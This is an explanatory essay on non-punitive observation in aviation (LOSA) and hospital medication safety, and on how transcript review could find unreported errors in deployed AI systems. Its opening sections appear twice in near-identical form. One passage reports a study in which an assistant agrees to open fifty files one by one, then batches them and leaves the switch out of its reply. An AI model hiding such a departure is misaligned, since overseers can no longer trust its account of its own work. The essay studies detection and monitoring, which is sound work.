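# Non-punitive observation to detect unreported errors in deployed AI systems

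## What is non-punitive observation?

Non-punitive observation is a way of finding errors by watching ordinary work. A trained observer watches a sample of normal jobs, whether or not anything goes wrong, and records what happens. The rule is that nobody will use the record against the people observed. Airlines do this in the cockpit through a programme called the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), and hospitals have sent observers to watch routine care. They do so for much the same reason, which is that staff report only some errors and machines record only some of the rest. A newer question is whether the method could also find errors in deployed AI systems.

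The US airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains the method in an advisory circular, *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006). In one of the circular's training exercises, an airliner is descending through 18,000 feet when the first officer performs the whole descent checklist from memory, which the airline's procedures forbid. The captain notices and ignores it. Every setting turns out to be correct. The answer key lists one error, which the captain detected but ignored, with no consequence for the flight.

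The airline would probably not hear of this otherwise, though the FAA does not say so explicitly. The first officer has no mishap to report, the captain has already let the matter pass, and the flight data would look like any other descent. An observer on the jump seat (a spare seat in the cockpit) writes it down because the job is to record departures from procedure however the flight turns out.

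A single entry of this kind is of little use until it is combined with entries from many other flights. The FAA reasons that if 5 percent of observed crews miss a required callout on the approach, the problem may lie with those crews, but if 50 percent miss it, the problem is probably the callout procedure. Observers can also notice shortcuts that experienced pilots have taught themselves, some clever and some unsafe. Examiners on formal check flights rarely see these shortcuts because pilots follow procedures strictly when they are being tested.

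### Errors, incidents and promises

An error is an action or omission that departs from what the operator or the organisation intended, whether or not harm follows. The operator is whoever is in charge of the task, such as the pilots of an aircraft or the person who gives an AI system its instructions. An incident is an event that caused harm or could have. A near miss is an incident that caused no harm.

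*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws the line between near misses and harm in the same place. Its example of an AI near miss is a political deepfake that social media platforms take down before it spreads. It also warns that people writing about AI had not agreed on a definition of "incident" by July 2025, and that some definitions exclude near misses. Two counts of AI incidents may therefore cover different kinds of events.

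Doing the checklist from memory is an error but, on most readings, not even a near miss, since nothing was set wrongly and no harm was imminent. In another FAA exercise, which is closer to a near miss, a captain lets the aircraft slow to 15 knots below its minimum manoeuvring speed in a turn, and the first officer points it out. A crew might well report that, but an incident reporting system has no obvious place for the checklist error, however honest its users are.

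A record is confidential if the collector may know who was involved but does not pass it on, and anonymous if nobody ever records the identity. Wei and Heim treat "anonymous" and "de-identified" as one category. The FAA's web page *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA)*, which lists the programme's ten characteristics, describes the programme as both anonymous and confidential. These descriptions can both be correct, for different parts of the process. The observer has sat behind the crew for hours and knows who they are, but keeps their identities confidential. The written form is anonymous because it carries no names, flight numbers or dates. The drawback of anonymity is that nobody can go back to an unknown crew and ask what they were thinking.

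Non-punitive means that a rule, within stated limits, stops anyone from using an observation or a report against the person concerned. LOSA observers do not grade anyone, and they are supposed to decline politely if a crew asks for feedback after landing. This is as much for practical reasons as out of kindness. Pilots who think management is spying on them will put on what the FAA calls an "angel" performance, and the airline will learn how its crews fly when they are worried rather than how they normally fly. This change in behaviour caused by being observed is called the observer effect. The FAA thinks that a single disciplinary use of an observation could permanently ruin the programme's credibility.

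### Three views of the same flight

The FAA compares LOSA with two programmes that run every day. Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) searches electronic data from the aircraft for exceedances, which are moments when a flight parameter passes a limit. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) collects voluntary reports of errors or hazards. The FAA describes FOQA as providing the airplane's perspective, ASAP the pilot's, and LOSA that of a neutral third party.

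The difference in viewpoint matters less, I think it fair to say, than the difference in what brings a case to anyone's attention.

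## What is non-punitive observation?

Non-punitive observation finds errors by watching ordinary work. A trained observer sits in on a sample of normal jobs, whether or not anything goes wrong, and records what happens under a rule that nobody will use the record against the people being observed. Staff report only some errors, and machines record only some of the rest, so airlines place observers in the cockpit through a programme called the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), and hospitals have sent observers to watch routine care. A newer question is whether the method could also find errors in deployed AI systems.

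*Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), an advisory circular from the US airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains the method and includes training exercises. In one exercise, an airliner is descending through 18,000 feet when the first officer performs the whole descent checklist from memory, which the airline's procedures forbid. The captain notices and ignores it. Every setting turns out to be correct. The answer key lists one error, which the captain detected but did not act on, and which had no consequence for the flight.

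Without an observer, the airline would probably not hear of this, though the FAA does not say so explicitly. The first officer has no mishap to report, the captain has already let the matter pass, and the flight data would probably look like those of any other descent. An observer on the jump seat (a spare seat in the cockpit) writes it down because the job is to record departures from procedure however the flight turns out.

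A single entry of this kind is of little use until it is combined with entries from many other flights. The FAA reasons that if 5 percent of observed crews get a callout wrong during descent, those crews may have a problem, but if 50 percent do, the problem is probably with the callout procedure. Observers can also notice shortcuts that experienced pilots have taught themselves, some clever and some unsafe. Examiners rarely see these shortcuts on formal check flights because pilots usually follow procedures when they are being tested.

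### Errors, incidents and promises

An error is an action or omission that departs from what the operator or the organisation intended, whether or not it causes harm. The operator is whoever is in charge of the task, such as the pilots of an aircraft or the person who gives an AI system its instructions. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An incident is any event that caused harm or could have, including a near miss.

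In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) use "near miss" and "incident" in the same way. Their example of an AI near miss is a political deepfake that social media platforms take down before it spreads. They also warn that, as of July 2025, people writing about AI had not agreed on a definition of "incident", and that some definitions exclude near misses. Two counts of AI incidents may therefore cover different kinds of events.

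Doing the checklist from memory was an error but, on most readings, not a near miss, since the crew had set nothing wrongly and no harm was imminent. In another FAA exercise, which comes closer to a near miss, a captain lets the aircraft slow to 15 knots below its minimum manoeuvring speed in a turn, and the first officer eventually points it out. A crew might well report that. An incident reporting system has no obvious place for the checklist error, however honest its users are.

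A record is confidential if the collector may know who was involved but does not pass it on, and anonymous if nobody ever records the identity. Wei and Heim treat "anonymous" and "de-identified" as one category, and the FAA's web page *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA)* describes the programme as both anonymous and confidential. These descriptions can both be true, for different parts of the process. The observer has sat behind the crew for a whole flight and knows who they are, so that knowledge is confidential. The written form is anonymous because it carries no names, flight numbers or dates. The drawback of anonymity is that nobody can go back to the crew and ask what they were thinking.

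An observation or report is non-punitive if a rule prevents anyone, within stated limits, from using it against the person concerned. LOSA observers do not grade anyone, and if a crew asks for feedback after the flight, the observer is supposed to decline politely. This policy is practical as well as kind, because pilots who think management is spying on them may put on what the FAA calls "angel" performance, and the airline will learn only how its crews fly when they are worried. Such a change in behaviour caused by observation is called an observer effect. The FAA thinks that using a single observation for discipline could permanently ruin the programme's credibility.

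### Three views of the same flight

The FAA compares LOSA with two programmes that collect data every day. Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) uses electronic data from the aircraft to find exceedances, which are moments when a flight parameter passes a limit. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) collects voluntary reports of errors and hazards. The FAA describes FOQA as giving the airplane's perspective, ASAP the pilot's, and LOSA that of a neutral third party.

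How a case comes to anyone's attention probably matters more than the viewpoint. FOQA and ASAP start from outcomes, either a limit that was passed or an adverse event that a crew decides to report. LOSA covers all the activity on the flights it samples, most of which crews manage well, so the airline can calculate how often a problem occurs. In the FAA's worked example, observers find an unstable approach on 16 percent of flights, the airline changes its procedures and training, and a second audit three years later finds 12 percent. Voluntary reports alone could not support that comparison, because a fall in their number might mean fewer errors or fewer people willing to report them.

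"Outcomes" is a slightly loose word for flight data, because sensors can record an uneventful descent as readily as a bad one. But FOQA searches that data for exceedances, which gives it no reason to look at the uneventful parts, so most of the flight is ignored. It also doesn't capture anything that is not a flight parameter, such as whether anybody read the checklist.

Observers also miss things. A pilot who files a report can mention personal or historical factors that an observer on the jump seat could not know about, though observers may catch errors that the crew never noticed. LOSA is also slow. One audit takes 6 to 12 months from planning to final report, and the FAA recommends one every three years. The FAA therefore suggests using the sources together. For example, reports of trouble at one airport can prompt more observations there, and flight data can be used to track a new approach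 procedure until the next audit.

This division is still current. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) lists recorded data, voluntary reports and observation separately, and the FAA lists the 2006 circular as active, but we can't tell from either how much the observer adds.

### The same views of an AI system

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task, such as opening and editing files. Its transcript is the stored record of one run, including inputs, outputs and tool calls. Chatbot conversations also have transcripts. Many transcripts include visible reasoning, also called chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards its answer.

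A system is deployed when people use it for real work, including when a company uses its own systems in-house. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports on such a case, which OpenAI describes as internal deployment. Tests do not count as deployment, even when they use the same model. Wei and Heim use a broader scope that includes harm a model causes during training or testing.

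With those terms, the FAA's comparison carries over roughly as follows.

| Source | At an airline | For a deployed AI system | What brings a case to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's record | Flight data | Automated logs, such as tool calls | A value passes a limit or a rule triggers an alert |
| Account from someone involved | Crew's voluntary report | Reports by staff and users | Somebody sees a problem and chooses to report it |
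| Independent observer | LOSA | Reading or watching a sample of ordinary use | Selection for the sample |

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes a close AI counterpart to the checklist. An auditor tells an AI assistant to open each of fifty files individually, without scripts. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty in a single batched call. The summary might be right, and nothing in the reply reveals the switch, but the tool-call log contains one call instead of fifty.

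In Shin's experiments, none of six models followed such instructions under the default wording. Nine people who read only the models' text failed to identify any of the fifteen sessions in which a model had complied. Compliance rose from zero to about 75 percent when Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, so the fault may lie in the set-up, as with the callout that half the crews get wrong. The results come from staged sessions with older models such as GPT-4o, reported in a single-author preprint, and cannot be used to estimate a rate for deployed systems. They suggest, however, that an observer who sees only the conversation will miss this sort of error.

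They also show that the table's distinction between automated logs and observation is weaker for AI agents. A cockpit observer sees things that no instrument records, but an AI agent's automated log and the observer's material are largely the same record, because the transcript already contains the tool calls. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) describes monitoring tools that capture logs, traces and metrics from agents for later inspection. Observation adds the decision to read some runs in full when no alert has pointed to them.

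The middle row fits AI systems less well. An ASAP report comes from the person who flew the aircraft, whereas staff and users who complain about an AI system are more like passengers. They see the output but often little of how it was produced. Wei and Heim note that some developers have no channel for reports of harm. The closest equivalent to a pilot's report would be a self-report, which is a model's statement about what it did, why, or whether it erred, but in Shin's example the assistant's own words were the misleading part.

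The neutral third party can come from inside the organization. Most LOSA observers are active pilots at the airline they observe, with perhaps 10 to 20 percent from outside. They are neutral because they are not flying the aircraft and are not there to judge the crew. By that standard, a company's own staff could read transcripts, and so could an automated reviewer, a language model that reads transcripts and flags possible errors. At OpenAI, according to Tarre, a model reviews finished sessions of the company's coding agents and passes suspicious ones to people. Such review is much narrower than third-party assessment of a whole company's safety practices, the subject of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). But the pilots' association also jointly sponsors LOSA, and Wei and Heim point out that the AI industry has almost no unions. An AI company that reads its own transcripts has no comparable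 partner to hold it accountable.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) give one reason to observe ordinary AI use. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, they argue that the most important failures in deployed systems often look so much like normal operation that users and organisations overlook them and then get used to them. When a model has tools, a small misreading can alter data or permissions instead of only producing a wrong sentence. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how often these failures occur. If the argument is right, alerts and complaints will be least reliable for detecting the most important errors.

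### Who could be punished

At an airline the promise has an obvious beneficiary, the pilot. With AI there are three candidates: the employee, the company and the model.

The employee's case applies most directly to AI systems. Wei and Heim name fear of identification and reprisal as a main reason people do not report errors, and an engineer who approved an agent's faulty change has the same worry as a first officer. But a transcript contains what people typed as well as what the system did, so anyone who reads it to find the system's errors also sees human errors. If a promise not to punish covered only those who submit reports, it would leave out other people whose instructions are in the transcript.

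A company that reports its own failures can face regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot discusses the Linux Foundation's proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange and agrees that AI firms need somewhere to share failures without those consequences. But the pilot objects to who would run it, arguing that aviation's reporting system works because the reports go to NASA, which neither regulates airlines nor competes with them. StateScoop covered a framework from Utah and the Aspen Institute for investigating generative AI incidents that also puts prevention ahead of enforcement.

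Leniency towards companies is harder to defend than leniency towards pilots, because the people a company has harmed may want redress and penalties sometimes work. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari in which mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut identity-theft complaints by about 10 percent, possibly because it deterred careless firms. Wei and Heim also find that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare, since the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. LOSA largely avoids this conflict because the airline makes its promise to its own crews and has no duty to show the FAA the results.

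The word "punish" may not apply to the model. It has no licence or salary to lose, and it cannot refuse observation as a flight crew can. But the developer can retrain or fine-tune it, which Wei and Heim mention as the ordinary response to a hazard in a model. Airlines also use LOSA findings for training, but they can teach pilots a better procedure without holding any one flight against its crew. A developer cannot make this separation when training a model on its own observed errors, because the correction acts directly on the system that was observed. The developer also could not promise never to retrain the model, since the errors would then remain. Any promise would have to be narrower, perhaps about which observations may enter training and in what form. Whether a model needs such a promise depends on whether training can act as a penalty that teaches it to hide its errors.

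## How is an observation programme run?

LOSA grew out of doubts among Delta Air Lines managers in 1994 about whether pilots were using their new training in crew resource management (CRM) on ordinary flights. The three-day course taught pilots to communicate, share out the work and check one another. Klinect, Murray and colleagues recall in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* that many managers trusted simulator sessions and check flights to expose gaps in a pilot's skills, but not to show how crews really worked together.

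Delta turned to the University of Texas at Austin. According to the FAA, researchers there had begun developing the method in 1991 with FAA funding. Within three months, observers from the airline and the university had watched more than 450 scheduled flights and rated leadership, workload management and similar behaviours. A letter assured Delta's pilots that these were not check flights and that all the data would go straight to the university. TWA, US Airways and American Airlines soon ran audits too. According to *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, teamwork on scheduled flights was quite different from the picture of it in the typical training department.

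These early audits covered teamwork. The researchers added threats and errors in a 1996 audit at Continental Airlines (the FAA's history dates this work to 1997), and the name LOSA came with the change. By 2013 the archive held over 20,000 observations from more than 70 airlines. Air France was a later adopter. According to Breaking Travel News' *Air France sits on key AF 447 report*, outside reviewers urged the airline to observe pilots on actual flights after the loss of Flight 447 in 2009. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Air France carried out a LOSA in 2011 and that its maintenance business launched a version for mechanics in 2014. In June 2023 the FAA still described LOSA as a key element of an airline's safety management. Wide adoption shows that airlines find the method acceptable, but it doesn't show whether the method makes flying safer.

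### Threats, errors and undesired states

Observers need a common scheme for describing what they see, and LOSA uses the threat and error management model. A threat is an event outside the flight crew's influence that complicates the flight and needs their attention, such as a thunderstorm, a late change of runway or someone else's mistake. In one of the FAA's exercises, the ground crew load 2,000 pounds too little fuel and the first officer notices. The answer key lists one threat and no errors, because the pilots did nothing wrong.

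An undesired aircraft state is a position, condition or attitude of the aircraft that results from the crew's actions and clearly reduces safety margins. Letting the aircraft get too slow in a turn is an error, and being too slow is the undesired state. Another common example is an unstable approach, in which the aircraft is near the ground and at the wrong speed, descending too fast or off the proper path.

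The model traces each event to its outcome. The crew may deal with a threat, or the threat may lead them into an error. They may then "trap" the error (catch it before it matters), make it worse, or fail to respond because they missed or ignored it. The error may have no effect, lead to another error, or put the aircraft in an undesired state, from which the crew have another chance to recover.

ICAO sorts errors into five types:

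- Intentional noncompliance is a wilful departure from rules or procedures.
- A procedural error is a flawed attempt to follow them, including forgetting a step.
- A communication error is a message that somebody misunderstands, gets wrong or fails to pass on.
- A proficiency error comes from a lack of knowledge or flying skill.
- An operational decision error is a choice that no rule covers and that adds unnecessary risk.

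A dull briefing that breaks no rule and adds no risk does not count as an error. ICAO doesn't say so, but tying errors to rules means that pilots have more ways to commit an error at an airline with more detailed procedures, so raw error counts from two airlines may not be comparable.

### From the agreement to the repeat audit

An audit starts when management and the pilots' association sign an agreement promising confidentiality and no discipline. The audit's developers later set up a private organisation, the LOSA Collaborative, to help airlines run audits. It turns away any airline without such an agreement.

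The airline's own departments have to support the audit too. ICAO describes a large airline whose safety department sent observers into cockpits under its own name. The data were valid, but the flight operations and training departments felt threatened and were not very receptive. A few years later the same airline ran a successful LOSA with both departments and the union on the steering committee.

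Every pilot then receives a letter, which the FAA advises sending at least a month before the first observation. At US Airways in October 2000, the heads of flight operations, training and safety sent it jointly with the chairman of the union's safety committee. They named the three observers coming from the University of Texas and invited pilots to check their credentials.

Management and the pilots' association each list candidate observers, and the airline asks the people on both lists. Training typically takes five days: two in the classroom, two on trial flights and one to compare notes and settle differences in coding. The FAA's figure of two to three days covers only the classroom training. As a rule of thumb, the FAA advises at least 50 observations per aircraft type for a representative sample.

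On the day, the observer asks the crew for permission and walks away while they discuss it. If they refuse, the observer finds another flight and asks no questions. Refusals are rare, and Klinect and colleagues would suspend the project if there were many. In the cockpit, the observer jots a few words in a pocket notebook, fills in the form afterwards, and interrupts only if the flight seems to be in serious and immediate danger. During a quiet part of the cruise, the observer may also ask the pilots how training differs from real operations and what they would change. None of the questions on ICAO's list is about errors the observer has just seen.

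Writing up one flight can take three or four hours, so the LOSA Collaborative tries to limit each observer to 15 flights. The form has codes for every threat and error, and space for a narrative of each phase of the flight. Observers are experts on flying but not on the codes, so an analyst reads each narrative and corrects the coding to match. A "data-cleaning roundtable" of three to five airline representatives then goes through the raw data with the analyst. If an observer has recorded a missed callout that the airline's manual never required, the group deletes the error.

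The analyst looks for patterns and turns them into targets, such as reducing unstable approaches or simplifying a checklist. ICAO advises the report's author to leave the solutions to the departments concerned. The airline should tell its pilots the results soon, or they will assume nothing came of the audit. It should repeat the audit after two or three years. The FAA also recommends waiting at least a year after a major accident, since pilots will be too sensitive to observation to behave normally.

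Many airlines seem to have trouble using the results. Werfelman (2013), in *Intentionally Noncompliant*, reports a talk in which Klinect, by then head of the LOSA Collaborative, complained that airlines often hand the data to people who are "always fighting the latest crisis". He wanted a separate review board, mainly of line pilots, to work through the findings.

Klinect and colleagues reduce the whole procedure to ten operating characteristics and refuse to call an audit a LOSA unless it has them all.

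| Characteristic | In practice | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Jump-seat observation of normal flights | No check flights or training flights | The overall purpose |
| 2. Anonymous, confidential collection | No names, dates or flight numbers | Trust in the process |
| 3. Voluntary participation | Any crew can refuse | Trust in the process |
| 4. Joint sponsorship | Management and pilots sign an agreement | Trust in the process |
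| 5. Safety-targeted form | One framework for all observers | Data quality |
| 6. Trusted and trained observers | Mostly the airline's own line pilots | Trust in the process |
| 7. Trusted data collection site | A joint appointee or an outside body holds the forms | Data quality |
| 8. Data-cleaning roundtable | Airline representatives check entries against procedures | Data quality |
| 9. Targets drawn from the data | Patterns decide the priorities | Data quality |
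| 10. Feedback to pilots | Pilots hear the results and the plan | Trust in the process |

The right-hand column follows the developers' grouping, which is a little imprecise. Training observers surely improves the data as much as it builds trust, and forms are stored outside the airline mainly to keep them away from managers.

Some airlines have been less happy with the list than others. The chapter on US Airways' experience in ICAO's manual advises airlines that are uncomfortable promising no discipline to at least make the forms untraceable. This is probably a workable fallback, since managers cannot easily punish a crew they cannot identify, but it leaves pilots relying on the forms being untraceable instead of on an agreement.

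### One flight on the form

ICAO publishes a completed sample form for a Boeing 757 flight from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles. The captain has 35 years of airline experience. The first officer, who is flying, has been on the 757 for one month.

The crew leave late and the captain rushes. Construction has closed the last 2,000 feet of their runway, but his briefing doesn't mention it, so they have no plan for a rejected take-off. The observer records the construction as a threat that the crew mismanaged. The other three threats come near Los Angeles, where air traffic control changes the runway, then offers the crew a choice of two, all in heavy traffic. The crew handle these well. The observer also records five errors.

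| Error | Type | Coded response | Coded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer does not set the airspeed markers for take-off | Procedural | Failed to respond | Another error |
| First officer skips the checklist item that would have caught this | Procedural | Failed to respond | Inconsequential |
| First officer calls for flaps up too early, and the captain waits | Procedural | Trapped | Inconsequential |
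| Pilots repeatedly fail to cross-check altitude changes | Intentional noncompliance | Failed to respond | Inconsequential |
| First officer lets the aircraft drift left on final approach | Proficiency | Trapped | Undesired state |

The undesired state was a landing left of the runway's centreline, which the crew corrected without further trouble.

Some of the codes seem inconsistent with the rest of the form. The observer coded the airspeed markers as an error that nobody detected, yet in the narrative the first officer notices it during the take-off roll and says "Missed that one." Perhaps detection that late doesn't count. The coding of the drift is harder to explain. It is coded as trapped, which ICAO defines as an error that the crew manage to an inconsequential outcome, but the same line of the form gives the outcome as an undesired state, and the observer calls the error mismanaged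 in a comment. If a model answer in the official manual has this problem, real forms presumably also contain inconsistencies for the analyst and the roundtable to resolve.

On this form, the observer also rated the crew's behaviour from 1 (poor) to 4 (outstanding), which complicates the claim that observers do not grade anyone. The crew got a 1 for cross-checking before take-off and a 4 for the approach briefing, and the captain's contribution scored lower than the first officer's. LOSA rules out only grades that reach the pilots or their employer with a name attached.

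### Turning forms into rates

In Klinect, in *LOSA Data Analysis*, a set of slides for airline safety staff, two percentages summarise the coded forms:

- Prevalence = flights with at least one event of a given kind ÷ all flights observed.
- Mismanagement = events of that kind that the crew mismanaged ÷ all events of that kind.

A threat is mismanaged if it is linked to a crew error, and an error is mismanaged if it is linked to another error or to an undesired aircraft state. In Klinect's example, 61 percent of an airline's flights had a threat from air traffic control, such as a difficult clearance, compared with an archive average of 54 percent. Observers recorded 342 of these threats and linked 27 to crew errors, a mismanagement rate of about 8 percent, compared with an archive average of 14 percent. The airline's crews therefore met these threats more often than average but managed them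 better.

An error type can rank high on one of the two percentages and low on the other. In another of Klinect's tables, observers recorded 149 callout errors, more than in any other category, but only 8 of them (5 percent) were mismanaged, meaning that they led to something worse. Observers recorded just 53 errors in manual handling and flight control, but 41 of those (77 percent) were mismanaged. An airline that targeted only its most frequent error would therefore put its effort in the wrong place.

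Klinect starts with these rates and then "drills down". Crews mismanaged 9 percent of threats from aircraft faults and related problems, but 22 percent (13 of 59) on one fleet. Across all fleets, they mismanaged 13 percent of malfunctions that took them by surprise. Individual narratives then help to explain the numbers. In one, a warning light for the auxiliary power unit came on while the aircraft was taxiing. The crew discussed it, decided that an air inlet door was slightly open, and took off with the light still on, without running the required checklist. The resulting target was better handling of unexpected malfunctions.

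Whether an error counts as mismanaged depends only on the outcome, not on how the crew respond, as Klinect confirmed in a clarification to Werfelman's article. Pilots who respond sensibly to an error but end up too high on the approach have mismanaged it, while pilots who ignore an error without consequence have not. The mismanagement rate therefore partly measures luck. Over hundreds of events the luck should mostly average out, but the rate is a poor guide to how well any one crew behaved.

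### Did flying get safer?

The best-known evidence comes from Continental. After its 1996 audit, the airline gave every pilot a course in error management and made other changes, then audited again in 2000. Klinect and colleagues quote Captain Don Gunther, the airline's manager of human factors training, who reported a 70 percent fall in approaches that did not meet the stability criteria and better use of checklists.

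This is an airline's own before-and-after comparison, with no control group of similar airlines without an audit. Many other things can change at an airline in four years. Airlines also choose their targets because the first figures look bad, and unusually bad figures tend to improve somewhat by chance.

ICAO has somewhat better evidence from a pioneering airline that it does not name, which may well be Continental. The share of approaches that failed the criteria fell from 34.2 percent in 1996 to 13.1 percent in 1998, even though the later audit applied stricter criteria. The airline's flight data showed a similar decline. Flight recorders run whether or not an observer is on the jump seat, so this makes it unlikely that pilots were just flying more carefully when observed. But ICAO gives no figures for the flight data, and the examples come from only 100 flight segments. The evidence is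 good enough to believe that approaches improved, but it is much weaker on how much of the improvement the audit caused, and it doesn't measure accidents.

Another pair of audits, in Klinect's slides, shows that error detection can appear to worsen while other measures improve. Between the first and the second, unstable approaches fell from 11 to 4 percent of flights, and flights with a checklist error fell from 50 to 24 percent. Better monitoring was also a target, yet the share of errors that crews did not detect or respond to rose, as printed, from 38 to 61 percent. The slides do not explain the rise. It could be a misprint, or crews may have eliminated the errors that were easiest to catch, leaving the harder ones. The FAA raises the general possibility that pilots may follow checklists more faithfully while getting no better at noticing errors, so that the improvement is only cosmetic.

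### Do small violations matter?

In the LOSA archive, flights on which pilots broke rules on purpose also had more unintentional errors. According to Werfelman, observers recorded intentional noncompliance on 49 percent of flights, typically omitted altitude callouts or checklists done from memory. Flights with no intentional errors had an average of 2.1 unintentional ones, compared with 3.9 on flights with one intentional error and 7.5 on flights with two or more. The Pittsburgh flight, with one intentional error and four unintentional ones, is about average for its group.

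The average number of threats was about the same in all three groups, which counts against the explanation that difficult flights simply produce more errors of every kind. Klinect argues that small violations matter because of what a culture of noncompliance can lead to.

The finding is still a correlation. Careless crews might both skip callouts and make slips, in which case forcing them to make the callouts would not make them more careful. A thorough observer will also record more errors of both kinds than a lax one, which alone would produce some of the pattern.

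Observers also have to infer whether an error was intentional, unless the crew openly discusses breaking the procedure. Klinect concedes that "we can't get in the guy's head". If a crew misses the same callout four or five times in one phase of flight, observers code the misses together as one intentional error. The Pittsburgh observer applied the same reasoning to the altitude checks. Some of these "intentional" errors may therefore be repeated forgetfulness, and forgetful crews would make other slips too, which would strengthen the correlation. But the rule weakens the correlation by removing several misses from the unintentional count, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. The figures support treating frequent noncompliance as a warning sign, but they do not establish that it causes the other errors.

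### The French critique

Most of this evidence comes from people who developed LOSA, sell it or have adopted it. According to *Airlines data collection and LOSA*, the French civil aviation authority (DGAC) commissioned a study of the method partly because of the "great advertising" it had received, and partly to give airlines a realistic view of it. The study's first report, *State of the Art LOSA* (Joseph and Moulin, 2005), found that most of the available documents came from the University of Texas and that few were critical, so Joseph and Moulin also interviewed experts.

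Critics of the model acknowledge that it is easy to understand and covers successful flights as well as failures. Their main objection is that observation alone cannot reliably distinguish types of error. If a pilot uses the wrong phrase on the radio, the observer could call it a communication error, a procedural error or a lack of proficiency, and the right answer depends on what the pilot knew and meant. They also object to treating every lack of response as a failure, since an experienced pilot may notice a harmless error and sensibly leave it alone to focus on something else.

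Some of their criticism goes too far. They claim that the model implicitly treats all errors as caused by outside threats, but ICAO's form has a column for linking an error to a threat, and the Pittsburgh observer wrote "No" in it for all five errors. The objection about types is much stronger, and Klinect more or less concedes it in the remark about intent. It weakens the noncompliance finding more than the finding that unstable approaches fell. Whether a missed callout was deliberate depends on what the pilot was thinking, but an observer can judge whether an approach was stable by reading speed, rate of descent and position from the instruments.

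Joseph and Moulin, using a figure from Klinect, put the cost of one campaign at roughly €350,000 and point out that an airline needs two to measure any progress.

Their remedy is to debrief the pilots after the flight, which they consider the only way to learn how crews manage risk. LOSA's designers deliberately left out the debrief so that observers would not look like examiners. Airlines can still talk to pilots in other ways. Werfelman reports that some airlines in the archive have unstable approaches on fewer than 1 percent of flights, and that these airlines typically ask the pilots who flew one what happened.

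## How many errors do reports and logs miss?

LOSA's figures measure how often observers saw errors, but not how many of those errors the airline would have learned about anyway. Measuring that requires applying several methods to the same work and comparing the errors each one detects. Most of the good comparisons are of medication errors in hospitals, where each dose can usually be checked against a written order.

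In 2002 Flynn, Barker and colleagues compared direct observation, chart review (reading patients' records afterwards) and incident reports in 36 institutions. *How to get over with medication errors underestimation?* (Mansouri, Moazzeni and colleagues, 2024) reports that observation detected errors in giving drugs at a far higher rate than the other two methods, and that incident reports did worst. *Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods*, covering 28 comparative studies from 2000 to 2009, also ranks observation first and incident reports last.

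In *What are incident reports telling us?*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015) traced individual errors at two teaching hospitals in Sydney to see whether staff noticed and reported them. They audited 3,291 patient records for prescribing errors, such as a wrong drug or dose, and for signs that staff had noticed them. Observers also watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses. The team then checked which errors had an incident report. The prescribing half relied on reading records, so it is closer to reading an AI system's transcripts than to observing pilots from the cockpit.

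In *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (2024), Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues repeated the comparison at two Australian children's hospitals, using 7,785 records and 5,137 observed doses. Hamilothoris ran a smaller study in *A Comparison of Dispensing Error Detection Methods for the Department of Defense* (2008), which covered 3,293 prescriptions over 20 days at a US military pharmacy.

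| Work checked | Method | Errors found | Reported by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, all prescribing errors | Record audit | 12,567 | About 15 |
| Sydney, clinically important prescribing errors | Record audit | 539 | 7 |
| Sydney, doses given with at least one error | Observation | 2,043 | 0 |
| Children's hospitals, all prescribing errors | Record audit | 11,302 | 36 |
| Children's hospitals, potentially serious prescribing errors | Record audit | 2,224 | 25 |
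| Children's hospitals, errors in giving drugs | Observation | 2,883 | 0 |
| Military pharmacy, dispensing errors | Observation | 35 | 0 |

The lack of reports is most worrying at the children's hospitals, because 144 of those 2,883 errors were associated with actual harm to a patient. It is also hard to attribute to chance, since there would have been about nine reports if staff had reported errors in giving drugs as often as they reported prescribing errors. (The same calculation for Sydney gives only two or three, so the lack of reports there could be chance.) A wrong prescription stays in the chart, where a pharmacist or the next nurse may find it, but a wrongly given injection may leave no trace, and often only the nurse who gave it could report it.

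The Sydney hospital with more incident reports had fewer prescribing errors, so ranking the two hospitals by their reports would have put them in the wrong order. The researchers suggest that frequent reporting may reflect a good safety culture. Two hospitals are far too few to establish that, but they do show that a low number of reports doesn't guarantee a low number of errors.

### Unnoticed or unreported

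An error reaches an incident system only if somebody notices it and somebody reports it. *What are incident reports telling us?*, the Sydney team's summary for the healthcare quality society ISQua, gives figures for both steps. Staff noticed 118 of the 539 clinically important prescribing errors, or 22 percent, and reported 7. The other 421 apparently went unnoticed, although staff may have caught some of them without recording them.

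Staff reported seven of the 118 errors they noticed, about 6 percent. If they had reported everything they noticed, the incident system would still have missed 78 percent of the important errors. If they had noticed everything but still reported only 6 percent, it would have missed 94 percent. In Li and colleagues' data, staff noticed 580 of the 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors, about a quarter, and reported 25, about 4 percent of those they noticed. Li and colleagues name failure to detect errors as a likely major cause of low reporting. It does contribute, but failure to report noticed errors lost a larger share in their data.

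Harm may make people more willing to report errors. Of 40 prescribing errors associated with actual harm to a child, staff noticed 7 and reported 4. These numbers are very small, and staff still missed most of the harmful errors.

People who notice an error may still not report it. Writing a report takes time during a busy shift, and staff may see no benefit from it. They may think the error too trivial to mention, or they may fear blame, although legal protection is meant to reduce that fear. *Paediatric Emergency Nurses' Perception of Medication Errors* adds that reporting depends on how staff feel about the error and how much support they expect from their institution.

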